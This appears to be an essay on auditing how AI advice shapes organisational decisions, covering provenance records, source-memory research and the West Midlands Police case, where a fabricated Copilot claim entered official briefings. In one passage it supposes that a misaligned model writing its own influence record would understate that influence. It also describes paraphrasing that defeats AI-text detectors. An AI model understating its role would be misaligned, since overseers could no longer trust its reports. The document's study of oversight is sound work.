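A complete set of links could still leave the decision unexplained. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome but often lose the step between them. Brandes says a good record is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see what it did and did not settle, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. For the cut, that would mean recording what standard the committee applied, whether the six moves were permanent and how the interpretability team could object. Brandes also wants the decision-makers to write the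 record when they issue the decision, because a reader can't tell a later record from a rationalisation.

### Following the links back from the decision

Suppose the lab has the minutes and everything its computers can log, but nothing from A or B about the lunch. An auditor starts at the decision and follows the link to the meeting. The minutes show that the committee read version 3 of a memo, and the document system shows that B wrote it. Software can quickly answer questions like who wrote the memo. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes a system in which auditors can follow PROV links to find which model version drafted part of an argument and which person approved or changed it.

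The auditor then asks what B used. The document history lists a budget spreadsheet and last year's staffing plan, but no AI conversation. If the lab had asked B to declare any use of AI, B would have truthfully declared none.

Starting from the chat doesn't work either. The log has A's prompt, the ranking, the time and the model version, but the auditor can't trace the ranking any further because A wrote nothing else. The graph is in two pieces because it doesn't include the lunch that connects them. B's memo has an author, a full version history and a list of sources, so nothing appears to be missing, and the auditor would probably count the cut as a decision made without AI.

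B could partly fix this by recording that the lunch informed the memo. B wouldn't need to know that a model was involved or remember exactly what A said. The entry would give the auditor A's name, and A could then add the link from the lunch to the chat.

Even with both links, the auditor could not conclude that the chat informed the memo, because W3C states that wasInformedBy is not transitive. Suppose A gave B a budget figure at the start of lunch and consulted the model on a phone over dessert. The chat informed the lunch and the lunch informed the memo, but nothing from the chat went into the memo. PROV has no rule that makes wasDerivedFrom transitive either, since B might have used only something that A added to the ranking.

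PROV links are also weaker than the steps in Lewis's chains because they don't require the later event to have depended on the earlier one. To connect the chat to the memo, the auditor needs to know what information passed along each link, so an entry such as "A said that interpretability came last in the model's ranking" is much more useful than "discussed with A".

### Tools, authors and written statements

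A lab could have its tools create the links automatically. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) describes PROV-AGENT, which extends PROV to the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents and connects them to the rest of a scientific workflow. Bansal and Gangwani's *CreditMap* describes a system that intercepts calls to AI models, sorts the contributions to a research project into roles, and records them in a log built to reveal tampering. Across 45 sessions, the system captured an average of 6.7 different roles per session, compared with 4.7 under CRediT, an existing scheme for crediting contributors to research.

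Automatic capture doesn't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. But according to *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026), existing tools centre on the call to the model or the agent's actions, and omit the user's situation and assessment. They could record that A received the ranking, but not what A made of it. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) similarly distinguishes facts that materially governed an AI agent's action from facts the agent merely retrieved. A tool that linked every recent chat to every new memo would record many instances of exposure to AI output, but give the auditor very little evidence of whether that output influenced the memos.

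Authors could instead add links themselves, much as they cite papers. This is the only practical way to record the lunch conversation. Adding a citation takes seconds, but authors have to know that there was something to cite. A citation also shows that a source mattered, but not how.

A written statement of which suggestions someone accepted and rejected contains more information. It can show that a staff member accepted the model's point about two overlapping projects but rejected its cost estimates. Rejected advice leaves little trace in a memo, and without a record of it, an auditor can't tell whether staff follow a model's suggestions most of the time or only occasionally. Statements take the most staff time, though, and an honest one can be wrong. The people who never noticed the slant in their writing assistant would not have reported its influence.

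Statements can also contain very little explanation. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts. Brandes took 25 real statements from 25 platforms, coded them with a language model, and checked the results by hand. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. So providing a field for reasons doesn't guarantee that anyone will give them, though a lab that chose to keep records might take more care than platforms that are required to.

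These methods can complement each other. Tools can record conversations and versions of documents, authors can add spoken sources, and owners of important decisions can write a statement.

### AlgorithmWatch's template

The closest thing to a practical template for such a statement is a set of guidelines that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch produced in June 2026 for politicians, advisers and officials who use chatbots to inform decisions. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, argue that checking a chatbot's facts is not enough. A chatbot asked how best to reduce traffic might recommend congestion pricing because it is efficient, or public transport because it serves all income levels. Both answers are defensible but lead to different policies.

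The first step is to decide whether a use of the chatbot is in scope. It is in scope if the chatbot's selection, framing or emphasis might influence a decision, for example by affecting the goal, whose interests count most, the explanation of causes, the options considered or the justification. Copying data from documents into a table is out of scope, though someone should still check it for errors. Unclear cases are probably in scope.

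This test would suit a lab better than a rule based on the type of task. A's question about which projects to cut is obviously in scope, and most routine coding is not. But when Anthropic's staff had Claude Opus 4.6 debug its own evaluation infrastructure, they were asking it to explain causes, so that use would be in scope even though it looks like coding.

For each use in scope, the team names one owner and a different person to check the work. The owner does the work and is responsible for what it takes from the chatbot. In a fictional example, an official called Alex has to write a ministerial brief on traffic. Before opening the chatbot, Alex lists the main stakeholders, their interests and the likely trade-offs, and sends the list to Morgan, the manager who will check the brief. Alex and a colleague then mark everything they add to the list after using the chatbot.

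The list serves the same purpose as the notes Naaman makes before turning to AI, with the advantage that another person has a copy. If A had sent B such a list with interpretability at the bottom, an auditor would know that the model had at most reinforced A's view. If interpretability had been near the top, the auditor would have good evidence that something changed A's mind, and would have only a short period to search for the cause.

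Next, the owner challenges the chatbot's answers, for instance by repeating the question with a different goal or consulting experts, and keeps a short record that answers three questions:

1. Which parts of the work came from the chatbot or changed because of it?
2. Which of its suggestions did the team adopt, and which did it doubt or use only as a starting point for more research?
3. Where the framing or the choice of options mattered, what alternatives did the team explore, if any, and how?

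A might answer that the model supplied the ranking and moved interpretability from second place to last. After asking both project leads, A accepted the model's claim that two projects overlapped, but doubted its view that interpretability had produced little. When A asked again, but for the projects most likely to reveal a model with hidden aims, the model ranked interpretability first. Those answers would show a reader that the ranking depended on how A had phrased the question, which is information the committee never had.

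The checker then reads the record and can send the work back. In the scene, Morgan thinks the chatbot played too large a part in producing the shortlist of policies, so Morgan plans to ask outside experts for their own proposals before telling them what is on the shortlist. The team also occasionally reviews a sample of outputs and records together. In the example, the team looks at six briefs and finds that most chatbot answers start with congestion pricing, sometimes even when the prompt mentions fairness.

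The template does not cover the running example. The process applies to a workflow that ends in some output, such as a brief for a minister. A used a chatbot but was not producing anything, and B wrote the memo without one, so neither would have had to keep a record. A lab could close some of this gap by asking whoever writes any important memo to name the people whose opinions shaped it, and then asking those people the three questions.

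A ministry also differs from a lab. Alex is writing one brief and already has an approver, while a researcher may consult a model dozens of times a day about work that never becomes a brief. The guidelines don't require the full process for every prompt, but somebody would still have to decide which conversations belong together. A checker at a lab may well use the same model as the owner. Helming and Marsh warn that when several people get similar answers from chatbots, a team should attribute the similarity to shared influence instead of independent agreement. If Morgan tested Alex's shortlist by asking the same chatbot, the chatbot's approval would be little evidence that the shortlist was sound.

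### TRACE and code-authorship tags

Research software is beginning to collect some of this information during the work. Muellerklein's *TRACE* (2026), a project from the University of California, Berkeley, runs alongside a researcher's AI tools and records choices of method as a "decision chain". Each entry shows whether a person or the AI proposed an approach, whether the AI offered it unprompted or on request, and whether it was accepted, revised or rejected. It would matter a good deal to an auditor whether a model brought up cutting interpretability unprompted or only in answer to A's question.

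Five Berkeley projects have used TRACE. People and AI proposed decisions at roughly equal rates, and in 74% of contributions a person gave the direction and the AI did the work. People corrected or overrode the AI in just over 12% of cases. Muellerklein treats this as a measure of the AI's reliability, but a low rate of correction could also mean that people weren't checking carefully. Published papers rarely show whether an AI proposed approaches or only carried them out. In Muellerklein's review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models, the papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which decisions about method it had influenced.

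An unrelated project with the same name, *TRACE* (2026), comes with software, TRACE-OS, that records what a researcher asked an AI agent to do, what the agent chose, what someone checked and who accepted the result. Work stays marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it. Both systems record only what happens while someone is working with an AI, so if A accepted the ranking and closed the session, neither would record the lunch.

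Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a simpler system for programmers, is an open specification for tagging lines of code as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A tag can include the model's identifier and a link to the conversation that produced the lines, and a fingerprint of the text helps track code that moves. Cognition (2026), which makes AI coding tools, supports the idea. It argues that storing only the changed lines made sense in 2005, when the standard system for tracking code changes was created, but that programmers today don't have enough context.

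For code, this solves much of the linking problem, because the tool that writes a line can record which conversation it came from. But a valid tag may record only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50, without identifying the model or the conversation. Cursor also chose not to assess quality, and the format has no dedicated field for the reasons behind a change or for suggestions the programmer rejected.

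Advice that produces no lines of code gets no tag, even if it persuades a researcher that a safety test isn't worth building. If a model explains an approach and the researcher then types the code unaided, the lines will probably be tagged as human. A similar system for documents would correctly label every sentence of B's memo "human".

### Letting an AI write the record

The easiest way to keep any of these records would be to have the model write them. Some programmers already do this. Osmani (2024), in *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding*, suggests having a coding assistant log what it did, how and why. The assistant can use a consistent format, update the log as it works and perhaps note alternatives that a hurried programmer would leave out. Osmani found such logs very useful in practice, but warns programmers to review them regularly because they are responsible for the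 logs' accuracy.

A model's account of its own influence is harder to verify than a log of code changes, which a programmer can compare with the code. Suppose the model that ranked interpretability last also drafts A's record, and writes that A asked for an overview and chose interpretability after weighing the options. Each statement is defensible, but a reader would think the model had little influence. This needn't be deliberate, since a slant that affected the ranking could also affect the summary, though a misaligned model would have a motive to understate its influence. In either case, the model has no information about what A did after the chat ended.

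Automatic checks on a record's format can miss defects in its content. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, each with a single defect, and ran them through a standard format check. It rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits of the decision were all blank. Brandes built further checks, but a false record can pass all of them, because checking whether a record is true requires outside evidence.

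Others who work on provenance have been similarly cautious. *Correct Is Not Governed* requires independently checkable evidence for each obligation and does not accept an AI agent's own claim to have finished a task as sufficient proof. Huynh and colleagues chose not to use generative AI to write their explanations of credit and school decisions because the explanations had to meet legal duties and generative models sometimes produce false statements.

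A lab could still save a lot of labour by dividing the work. Ordinary software can record the time, the model version, the prompt and the reply, and anyone can check those against the conversation log. A should write the part about what A accepted and why, preferably before seeing a draft from the model. Otherwise the draft would have the same effect as the writing assistants in the experiments, and A might come to believe the model's account. Someone else can then compare a sample of the statements with the full conversations. If an AI does this, it should be a different model from the one that gave the advice, although two models trained on similar data may share biases.

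## Why links go missing: paraphrase, faulty memory and silence

Staff can only record AI advice that they recognise, remember and are willing to mention. At lunch, A put the ranking in A's own words, so B may have thought it was only a colleague's opinion. A week later, A might have forgotten that the ranking came from a model, or might have remembered but preferred B to think of it as A's own judgement. All of these lower coverage, the share of AI-informed decisions whose links to AI conversations the lab records, but they call for different remedies. A form with a question about AI use might remind someone who forgot, but it won't make someone who is hiding the model's role disclose it.

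### Restating advice

Suppose the model tells A that interpretability research has produced few findings that changed a release. A tells B that the team isn't producing enough to justify its size, and B writes that the lab should shift people to work with quicker results. Each version is a fair restatement of the one before, but the first and last share hardly any words. A search of the logs for B's phrases would find nothing. A reader who noticed the resemblance couldn't be sure the idea came from the model, since plenty of people might reach the same view of interpretability on their own.

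Nobody in this story has forgotten or hidden anything, so an auditor who interviewed A and B that evening might be able to reconstruct the whole chain. But people who put an AI's idea into their own words also tend to forget whose idea it was.

### An experiment on source memory

Source memory is the ability to recall where an idea came from, which is different from recalling the idea itself. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested it in 184 adults in the United States and Britain, three-quarters of whom used AI tools at least several times a week.

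In the first session, each person gave five ideas, in a few keywords each, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They worked alone on half of the problems and took ideas from a chatbot for the other half. They then wrote a sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas, again half of them alone and half with the chatbot. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste its text and could edit it only by deleting. When they worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting, so the researchers had a good record of where each idea and sentence came from.

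Nobody told the participants that a memory test was coming, and fewer than 10% guessed. About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea, and then the sentence itself, was their own or came with AI support, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about idea | Correct about sentence | Confidence about idea |
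|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants. The lowest, 37.7%, is for the combination closest to A's remark at lunch, in which an AI supplied the idea and a person supplied the words. This is a problem for an auditor, because memory was worst in the case where the wording helps least.

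It is also below the roughly 50% that people would have got right if they had simply forgotten and guessed at random, so these participants were leaning towards claiming the AI's ideas. A second analysis, designed to separate memory from guessing, supports this. Across all four combinations, people remembered the source of about 39% of the ideas they recognised. When they didn't remember, they guessed "my own" 57% of the time. Someone who remembered nothing and guessed at that rate would still have been right about 43% of the AI's ideas, which is more than these participants managed, so writing the sentence themselves seems to have pushed people further towards claiming the idea. For sentences, people remembered the source 62% of the time and otherwise guessed "AI" 60% of the time, perhaps because a polished sentence looks like a chatbot's work.

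Psychologists studied this kind of error, called cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism, long before chatbots existed. According to Zindulka and colleagues' review, the leading theory is that people work out where a memory came from by its features, such as what they saw at the time and how much thinking it took. When those features are thin, people rely on how familiar or easy the idea feels. In one earlier experiment, participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out material from an experimenter, and later confused the sources of a large proportion of the material. Other researchers found that people unknowingly claimed their partners' ideas after brainstorming together. A chatbot's answer is fluent and fits the person's question, so it may feel even more like their own thought than a colleague's remark does.

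### Odds, probabilities and what an answer is worth

Zindulka and colleagues report that, compared with work done entirely by the person, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when the AI gave the idea and the person wrote the sentence. In the reverse case, they were 86% lower. It would be easy to read the first figure as a 95% fall in accuracy, which would leave people right about one time in twenty. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

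- **Person's idea, person's sentence:** 92.4 ÷ 7.6, or about 12 right answers for each wrong one.
- **AI's idea, person's sentence:** 37.7 ÷ 62.3, or about 0.6 right answers for each wrong one.

The odds of a right answer fell by 95%, from 12 to 0.6. The probability fell by 55 percentage points, from 92.4% to 37.7%, a drop of about three-fifths. In the reverse case, the odds were about 1.8 and the probability fell by 28 points. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who mistakes odds for probabilities will overestimate the change.

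An auditor needs to know how far to believe a person who says "that was my own idea". Suppose a person puts 200 ideas into words, 100 from the AI and 100 of their own. At the rates in the experiment, they would claim about 62 of the AI's ideas and 92 of their own, so about 40% of their claims would be wrong. They would credit the AI with about 38 of its ideas and 8 of their own, so an admission of AI help would be right about five times in six. An admission is therefore much better evidence than a denial. At a lab where fewer ideas came from AI, denials would be right more often and admissions less often.

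When asked, people can also report links that never existed. They wrongly credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. They also said they had worked on about 39% of the sentences they had never seen but that concerned problems from their first session. If A had a dozen chats about staffing that month, A might sincerely connect the lunch remark to the wrong chat.

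Confidence is little help in telling good answers from bad. At the end of the study, people overestimated their overall accuracy fairly modestly, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. But when they had put an AI's idea into their own words, they rated their confidence in individual answers at 80 out of 100 on average and were wrong most of the time. Their more confident answers were also slightly less accurate than their hesitant ones. If A insisted that the ranking was A's own, the auditor should not treat that as evidence.

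### How much of this applies to lab staff

The experiment probably made memory look worse than it would be at a lab. Participants produced 40 small ideas in about 75 minutes, switching between working alone and working with AI, and had no reason to care which ideas came from which. A research manager makes far fewer staffing recommendations and might well remember an afternoon spent arguing with a model about one of them. Staff can also reopen their old chats, which the participants couldn't.

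Other features of the experiment probably made memory look more reliable than it would be in practice. The experiment tested memory after six days, but an auditor might ask about a decision months later. Staff who consult a model dozens of times a day also have many more conversations to confuse. Every idea in the experiment had a recorded source, while an idea that emerges from an hour of conversation with a model may not clearly belong to either the person or the model.

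The study also had no condition in which people worked with a human partner, so it can't show whether AI's contributions are harder to remember than a colleague's. That matters little for tracing, since a lab loses the link either way. Zindulka and colleagues caution that their results might not extend to coding or to longer delays. A lab shouldn't assume the same percentages apply to its staff, but it should expect them to have poor memory for AI ideas they put in their own words, since that finding fits the older research reasonably well.

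In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka says that asking people afterwards how they created something doesn't give realistic results, and recommends documenting the process from the start. To follow that advice, A or B would have had to make a note of the lunch conversation the same day. But A had no reason to think a passing remark would matter until B wrote the memo.

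### Keeping quiet about AI use

Some people remember that they used AI but don't mention it. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that more than half of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. The true share could be higher, since someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it from a survey. But the answers include trivial uses, such as having a chatbot polish an email, so they don't show how often people conceal advice that shaped a decision.

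People have a reason to hide their use of AI. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with about 4,400 people. Those who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to see them as lazier and less competent than if they had used a different tool, and were less willing to tell their manager. Other participants, who read descriptions of employees, did rate those who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had other kinds of help.

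*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found a similar loss of trust across 13 experiments. People had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who didn't mention it, and the least trust in someone whose AI use was exposed by a third party. So staying silent protects trust only if nobody is likely to find out. A would have been fairly safe, because A's advice reached B over lunch.

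The penalty may be small at a company that builds AI and wants its staff to use it. In the experiments by Reif and colleagues, evaluators who often used AI were less inclined to hold its use against others. An engineer at a lab probably loses nothing by saying that a model wrote a script. But the lab pays A to judge which projects deserve staff, and A might feel that admitting an opinion came from a model meant admitting to not doing the job. None of these studies tested that situation, so it is a guess that people would most often stay silent about opinions they got from AI.

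When a record doesn't mention an AI's contribution, it can be hard to tell from outside whether the person forgot it or chose not to disclose it. Zindulka and colleagues point to earlier work on an "AI Ghostwriter Effect", in which people felt little ownership of text that an AI had written for them but still didn't publicly name the AI as its author.

Other people don't realise that they used AI. *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) cites James Arrowsmith, a lawyer who advises local authorities on AI, as saying that AI has crept into workplaces through search engines and browser plug-ins without employers noticing. This is a professional opinion, not a measurement. But someone who reads an AI summary above their search results could honestly say that they found the information on Google.

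These causes compound when a chain includes several people. To record the lunch in full, B has to remember that the point came from A, A has to remember that it came from the model, and both have to say so. Suppose each would remember 60% of the time and speak up 80% of the time, independently. The lab would record the whole chain only 23% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8). The missing chains would not be a random sample, which complicates any statistics an auditor compiles from the recorded ones.

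### West Midlands Police and the invented football match

The evidence so far concerns people who had little at stake. A British police force lost the link to an AI's output in a case that led to a parliamentary inquiry, and official documents show how the link was recovered.

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match against Aston Villa on 6 November. The group, which includes the council and the police, advises on the safety of events. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of the parliamentary inquiry, West Midlands Police were the main influence on the decision. A week later, the police gave the group a document setting out their evidence. It included a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in London in November 2023 that Microsoft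 Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later traced the claim in a letter to the committee (Guildford, 2026). According to the letter, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September to look up when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The result was emailed the same day to the "silver commander", the officer planning the operation, who noted it in the plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented it to a meeting of the "gold" group, which set the overall strategy. It then appeared in the document of 23 October. Another officer had separately searched Google.

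So the claim left traces at every stage inside the force. An investigator with the email, the plan and the October document could have followed it back to the intelligence manager without any AI logs. Senior officers lacked the first link, from the intelligence manager to Copilot.

### How the true source came out

In late November, *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police disputed the force's account of disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The next day Jones (2025), the policing minister, asked Guildford to clarify "the provenance of the intelligence" and his confidence in it. On 1 December, Guildford told the committee that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", not an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he went further and said that the force did not use AI. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he said an officer had found nothing in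 the football intelligence systems and had "basically Googled" for earlier matches. Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026) records Paul Kohler, a committee member, telling the Commons that he had asked about AI twice and received a denial each time.

Guildford said he learned of the error on 9 January, when the force was preparing material for the police inspectorate. Three days later he wrote to the committee to correct his evidence. He offered a "profound apology" and said he had honestly believed the Google explanation, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026).

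Cooke (2026), the head of the inspectorate, wrote to the home secretary on 14 January in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that Guildford had told inspectors the force used no AI for the document. Another interviewee told them clearly that the match came from a Copilot search, and called it "an AI hallucination". The inspectors had carried out 20 interviews and received about 200 documents. The published account attributes the link to this interviewee and doesn't describe anyone finding it by searching Copilot's records.

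That person may not have been the first to say it. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that people inside the force had already disclosed the use of AI by 6 January, the day Guildford denied it for the second time. The committee accepted that nobody had told him and that he did not mislead MPs on purpose, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He had been asking for explanations and passing on the answers he got. The correction came six weeks after the first public denial, while a parliamentary committee, a minister and an inspectorate were asking questions.

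The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reports that Guildford stepped down in January. On 26 August the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, announced that it was investigating him, three serving officers and a staff member. IOPC (2026) found an indication that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It is examining an allegation that the staff member got inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer, and Cooke's findings were also preliminary.

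### Paraphrase, memory or silence?

Silence is the explanation that best fits the official documents, at least at the start. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not initially disclose it to Guildford or the assistant chief constable. Someone who had broken a rule would have had a motive to keep quiet, but no published finding establishes why the intelligence manager or anyone else didn't mention Copilot sooner.

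Honest confusion is also possible. One officer had searched Google, so someone reconstructing events three months later could have attached the result to the wrong search. Guildford hadn't done the search himself, so his mistake was giving MPs a wrong second-hand account rather than misremembering. A lab director who assured an auditor that no AI had influenced a release might be in the same position.

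Restatement caused errors elsewhere in the document. The police wrote that Dutch forces had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a different match, in Paris. The figure in the force's own records of the conversation was about 2,000. Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said, because nobody recorded the meeting and the officer who attended typed the handwritten notes into an email eight days later, then threw them away. Guildford told MPs that the 5,000 figure was a "professional assumption". If B's memory of lunch were the only surviving record of A's chat, it could be just as inaccurate.

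### Did the AI's output affect the ban?

The invented match reached the commanders and ended up in the written case for the ban, so there was both exposure and uptake. It is much less clear whether it made a difference. The advisory group chose the ban on 16 October, a week before the date of the document containing the match. Cooke reviewed recordings of the spoken briefings before the decision and found that they did not include the document's inaccuracies, though he thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. The group met again on 24 October, and its chair called that meeting a wholly fresh look at the issue, so the document may have helped keep the ban in place. The watchdog's statement that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision" fits this second meeting better than the first.

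Copilot may have had more influence through claims that drew less attention. The committee called the force's view of the Amsterdam disorder the key factor in the move to ban away fans, and saw confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about the disorder also came from a Copilot query. A letter dated 10 October, before the group's decision, included material from an AI search. The letter described the disorder as well organised and aimed at Muslim communities, and said that people had been thrown into the river. According to the Dutch police, only one person, a Maccabi supporter, was thrown into the water, which was a canal.

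These claims took longer to trace. Cooke's letter in January went through eight inaccuracies in the document and attributed only the West Ham match to AI. The committee published the connection between Copilot and the Amsterdam claims on 22 February. Real disorder had taken place in Amsterdam, so investigators had several possible explanations for an exaggerated account, such as a misheard phone call or a biased officer. The West Ham match never happened, so the claim had no honest source, and people kept asking where it came from until somebody told them.

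A lab's staff, unlike the police force's, are free to use AI, so they have less reason to hide it, and the lab may keep logs of their chats. Copilot was also answering a factual question, while A asked for a judgement. But few labs' staffing decisions would draw scrutiny from a parliamentary committee, an inspectorate and a watchdog, which in the police case has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence.

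The biggest difference is that the police case contained an obvious falsehood. Suppose Copilot had invented nothing but had advised the intelligence manager to focus on the visiting fans' behaviour and give less space to threats against them from local people. The committee criticised the force for that imbalance. Every fact in the document could have been accurate, newspapers would not have had a fictitious match to report, and the force might still be officially saying "we do not use AI".

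## Recovering unrecorded links from logs and documents

The police inspectors learned about the Copilot search from an interviewee. If nobody at the lab mentions that a model ranked interpretability last, an auditor still has B's memo and the stored conversations of everyone who might have influenced it. Log matching means searching stored conversations for passages or ideas that reappear in later documents. It could recover links that staff forget or don't disclose, but links obscured by paraphrase are harder to recover.

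### How log matching works

The search has five steps:

1. **Store every reply.** The lab keeps each reply with its prompt, user, time and model version. Chats on a personal account, or with another company's model, are missing from the start.
2. **Turn the text into numbers.** Software cuts the replies into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. **Find the nearest matches.** Software splits the memo into separate claims, converts each one in the same way and looks for the stored passages closest to it.
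4. **Check dates and people.** The auditor discards a match if the claim was already in a draft saved before the chat, then asks whether the person who had the chat could have influenced the memo's author.
5. **Have a person judge.** Someone reads the chat and the memo side by side and decides whether the claim plausibly came from the chat.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

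To get a · b, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. Suppose a passage has the vector (3, 4) and a claim has the vector (4, 3). Then a · b is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A claim with the vector (4, −3) would score 0. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. The auditor sets a threshold and reads only the matches above it. Lowering the threshold finds more reworded advice but also more coincidental matches.

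B wrote the memo without AI, so the auditor would have to search the chats of everyone B talked to. At a lab where many people ask models about staffing, each extra person's chats add more coincidental matches.

### The 2023 experiment on reworded text

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of search to catch AI text that someone had reworded to avoid detection. They built a model that paraphrases whole paragraphs, changing the words and the order of the content. They then compared a search of stored replies with several other detectors, including a watermark, a statistical mark that software leaves in generated text. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

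The table shows how many answers written by GPT-2 XL, an early language model, each method caught. The searches covered 3,000 stored replies.

| Method | Original text | After heavy paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Search by shared words | 100% | 97.8% |
| Search by meaning | 100% | 87.7% |
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's AI-text classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| DetectGPT, a statistical detector | 74.9% | 7.6% |

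The word search still caught most paraphrases in larger databases. When the database grew from 1 million to 15 million replies from another model, the share it caught fell from 98.3% to 97.3% when the source material was books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% when it was Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing all of ChatGPT's output at the time would take 5 terabytes a month, so a lab should have enough storage to search its own staff's chats.

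Finding the source of B's memo is harder. The word search caught less than a quarter of paraphrases when given only about the first 20 words, and it needed about 50 to work well, but a claim in a memo is often a single sentence. The word search also did better than the search by meaning, which suggests that the paraphrases kept many distinctive words from the originals, whereas B's memo kept hardly any from the model's reply. And the method was designed to detect whether a text came from the model, while an auditor needs to know which conversation it came from.

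Repeated rewording makes this kind of search less accurate. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut accuracy by 75%. It was unclear whether the text had lost its original meaning or the search had failed to match it. The ranking was reworded only twice, in A's remark and B's memo, but neither A nor B was trying to preserve its meaning.

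### Matching ideas instead of wording

An auditor could use the vector search to shortlist chats, then have a language model read each one next to the memo and assess whether the claim could have come from that chat. The model might well connect "few findings that changed a release" with "work with quicker results", but a model that recognises such loose resemblances will also find more coincidences.

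The most convincing matches have details that two people would be unlikely to come up with separately, such as the same wrong figure, the same four reasons in the same order, or the invented West Ham game. This usually makes mistakes easier to match than sound advice.

### How many matches would be false

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 claims from a lab's memos, and 100 of them came from AI. The matcher finds 90% of those, which is 90 claims. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, which is 45 claims. So 45 of the 135 matches, or one in three, are false. The proportion depends heavily on how many claims came from AI in the first place, even if the matcher stays the same:

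| Claims from AI, out of 1,000 | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

An auditor wouldn't know which row applied, but could estimate it from the number of matches if the matcher's error rates were known. If x claims came from AI, the matcher should flag about 0.9x + 0.05(1,000 − x) of them, so 135 flagged claims would give x = 100. The auditor wouldn't know which 100 claims came from AI, but could roughly estimate coverage by comparing that total with the number of links staff had recorded.

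The lab could measure the false-match rate by running the matcher on memos written before its staff used AI, since every match would be a coincidence. This would probably underestimate the rate, because those memos discuss old projects that most current chats don't mention. To measure how many real links the matcher finds, the lab would need some memos in which staff had noted the AI's contributions at the time.

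A person who reads all 135 pairs should be able to rule out some of the false matches. The hardest to rule out are pairs where the chat and the memo make the same point for unrelated reasons.

### Who had the idea first

Even a correct match doesn't show that the idea came from the model, since A may have typed it into the prompt first. The auditor should therefore search the prompts as well as the replies, along with any documents A pasted into the chat and emails sent before it. If B had complained about interpretability's slow results in an email the previous month, the model can't have been the original source of B's view.

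The chat and the memo could also match because they have a common source, such as an internal report that both the model and B had read.

### Word frequencies and watermarks

Changes in vocabulary can also show that AI helped to write a text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) looked for words that had become unusually common compared with earlier years, much as epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's toll from excess deaths. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) applied a newer word-frequency method to the full texts of open-access biomedical papers and estimated that 89% of them had excess AI-associated vocabulary by the end of 2025.

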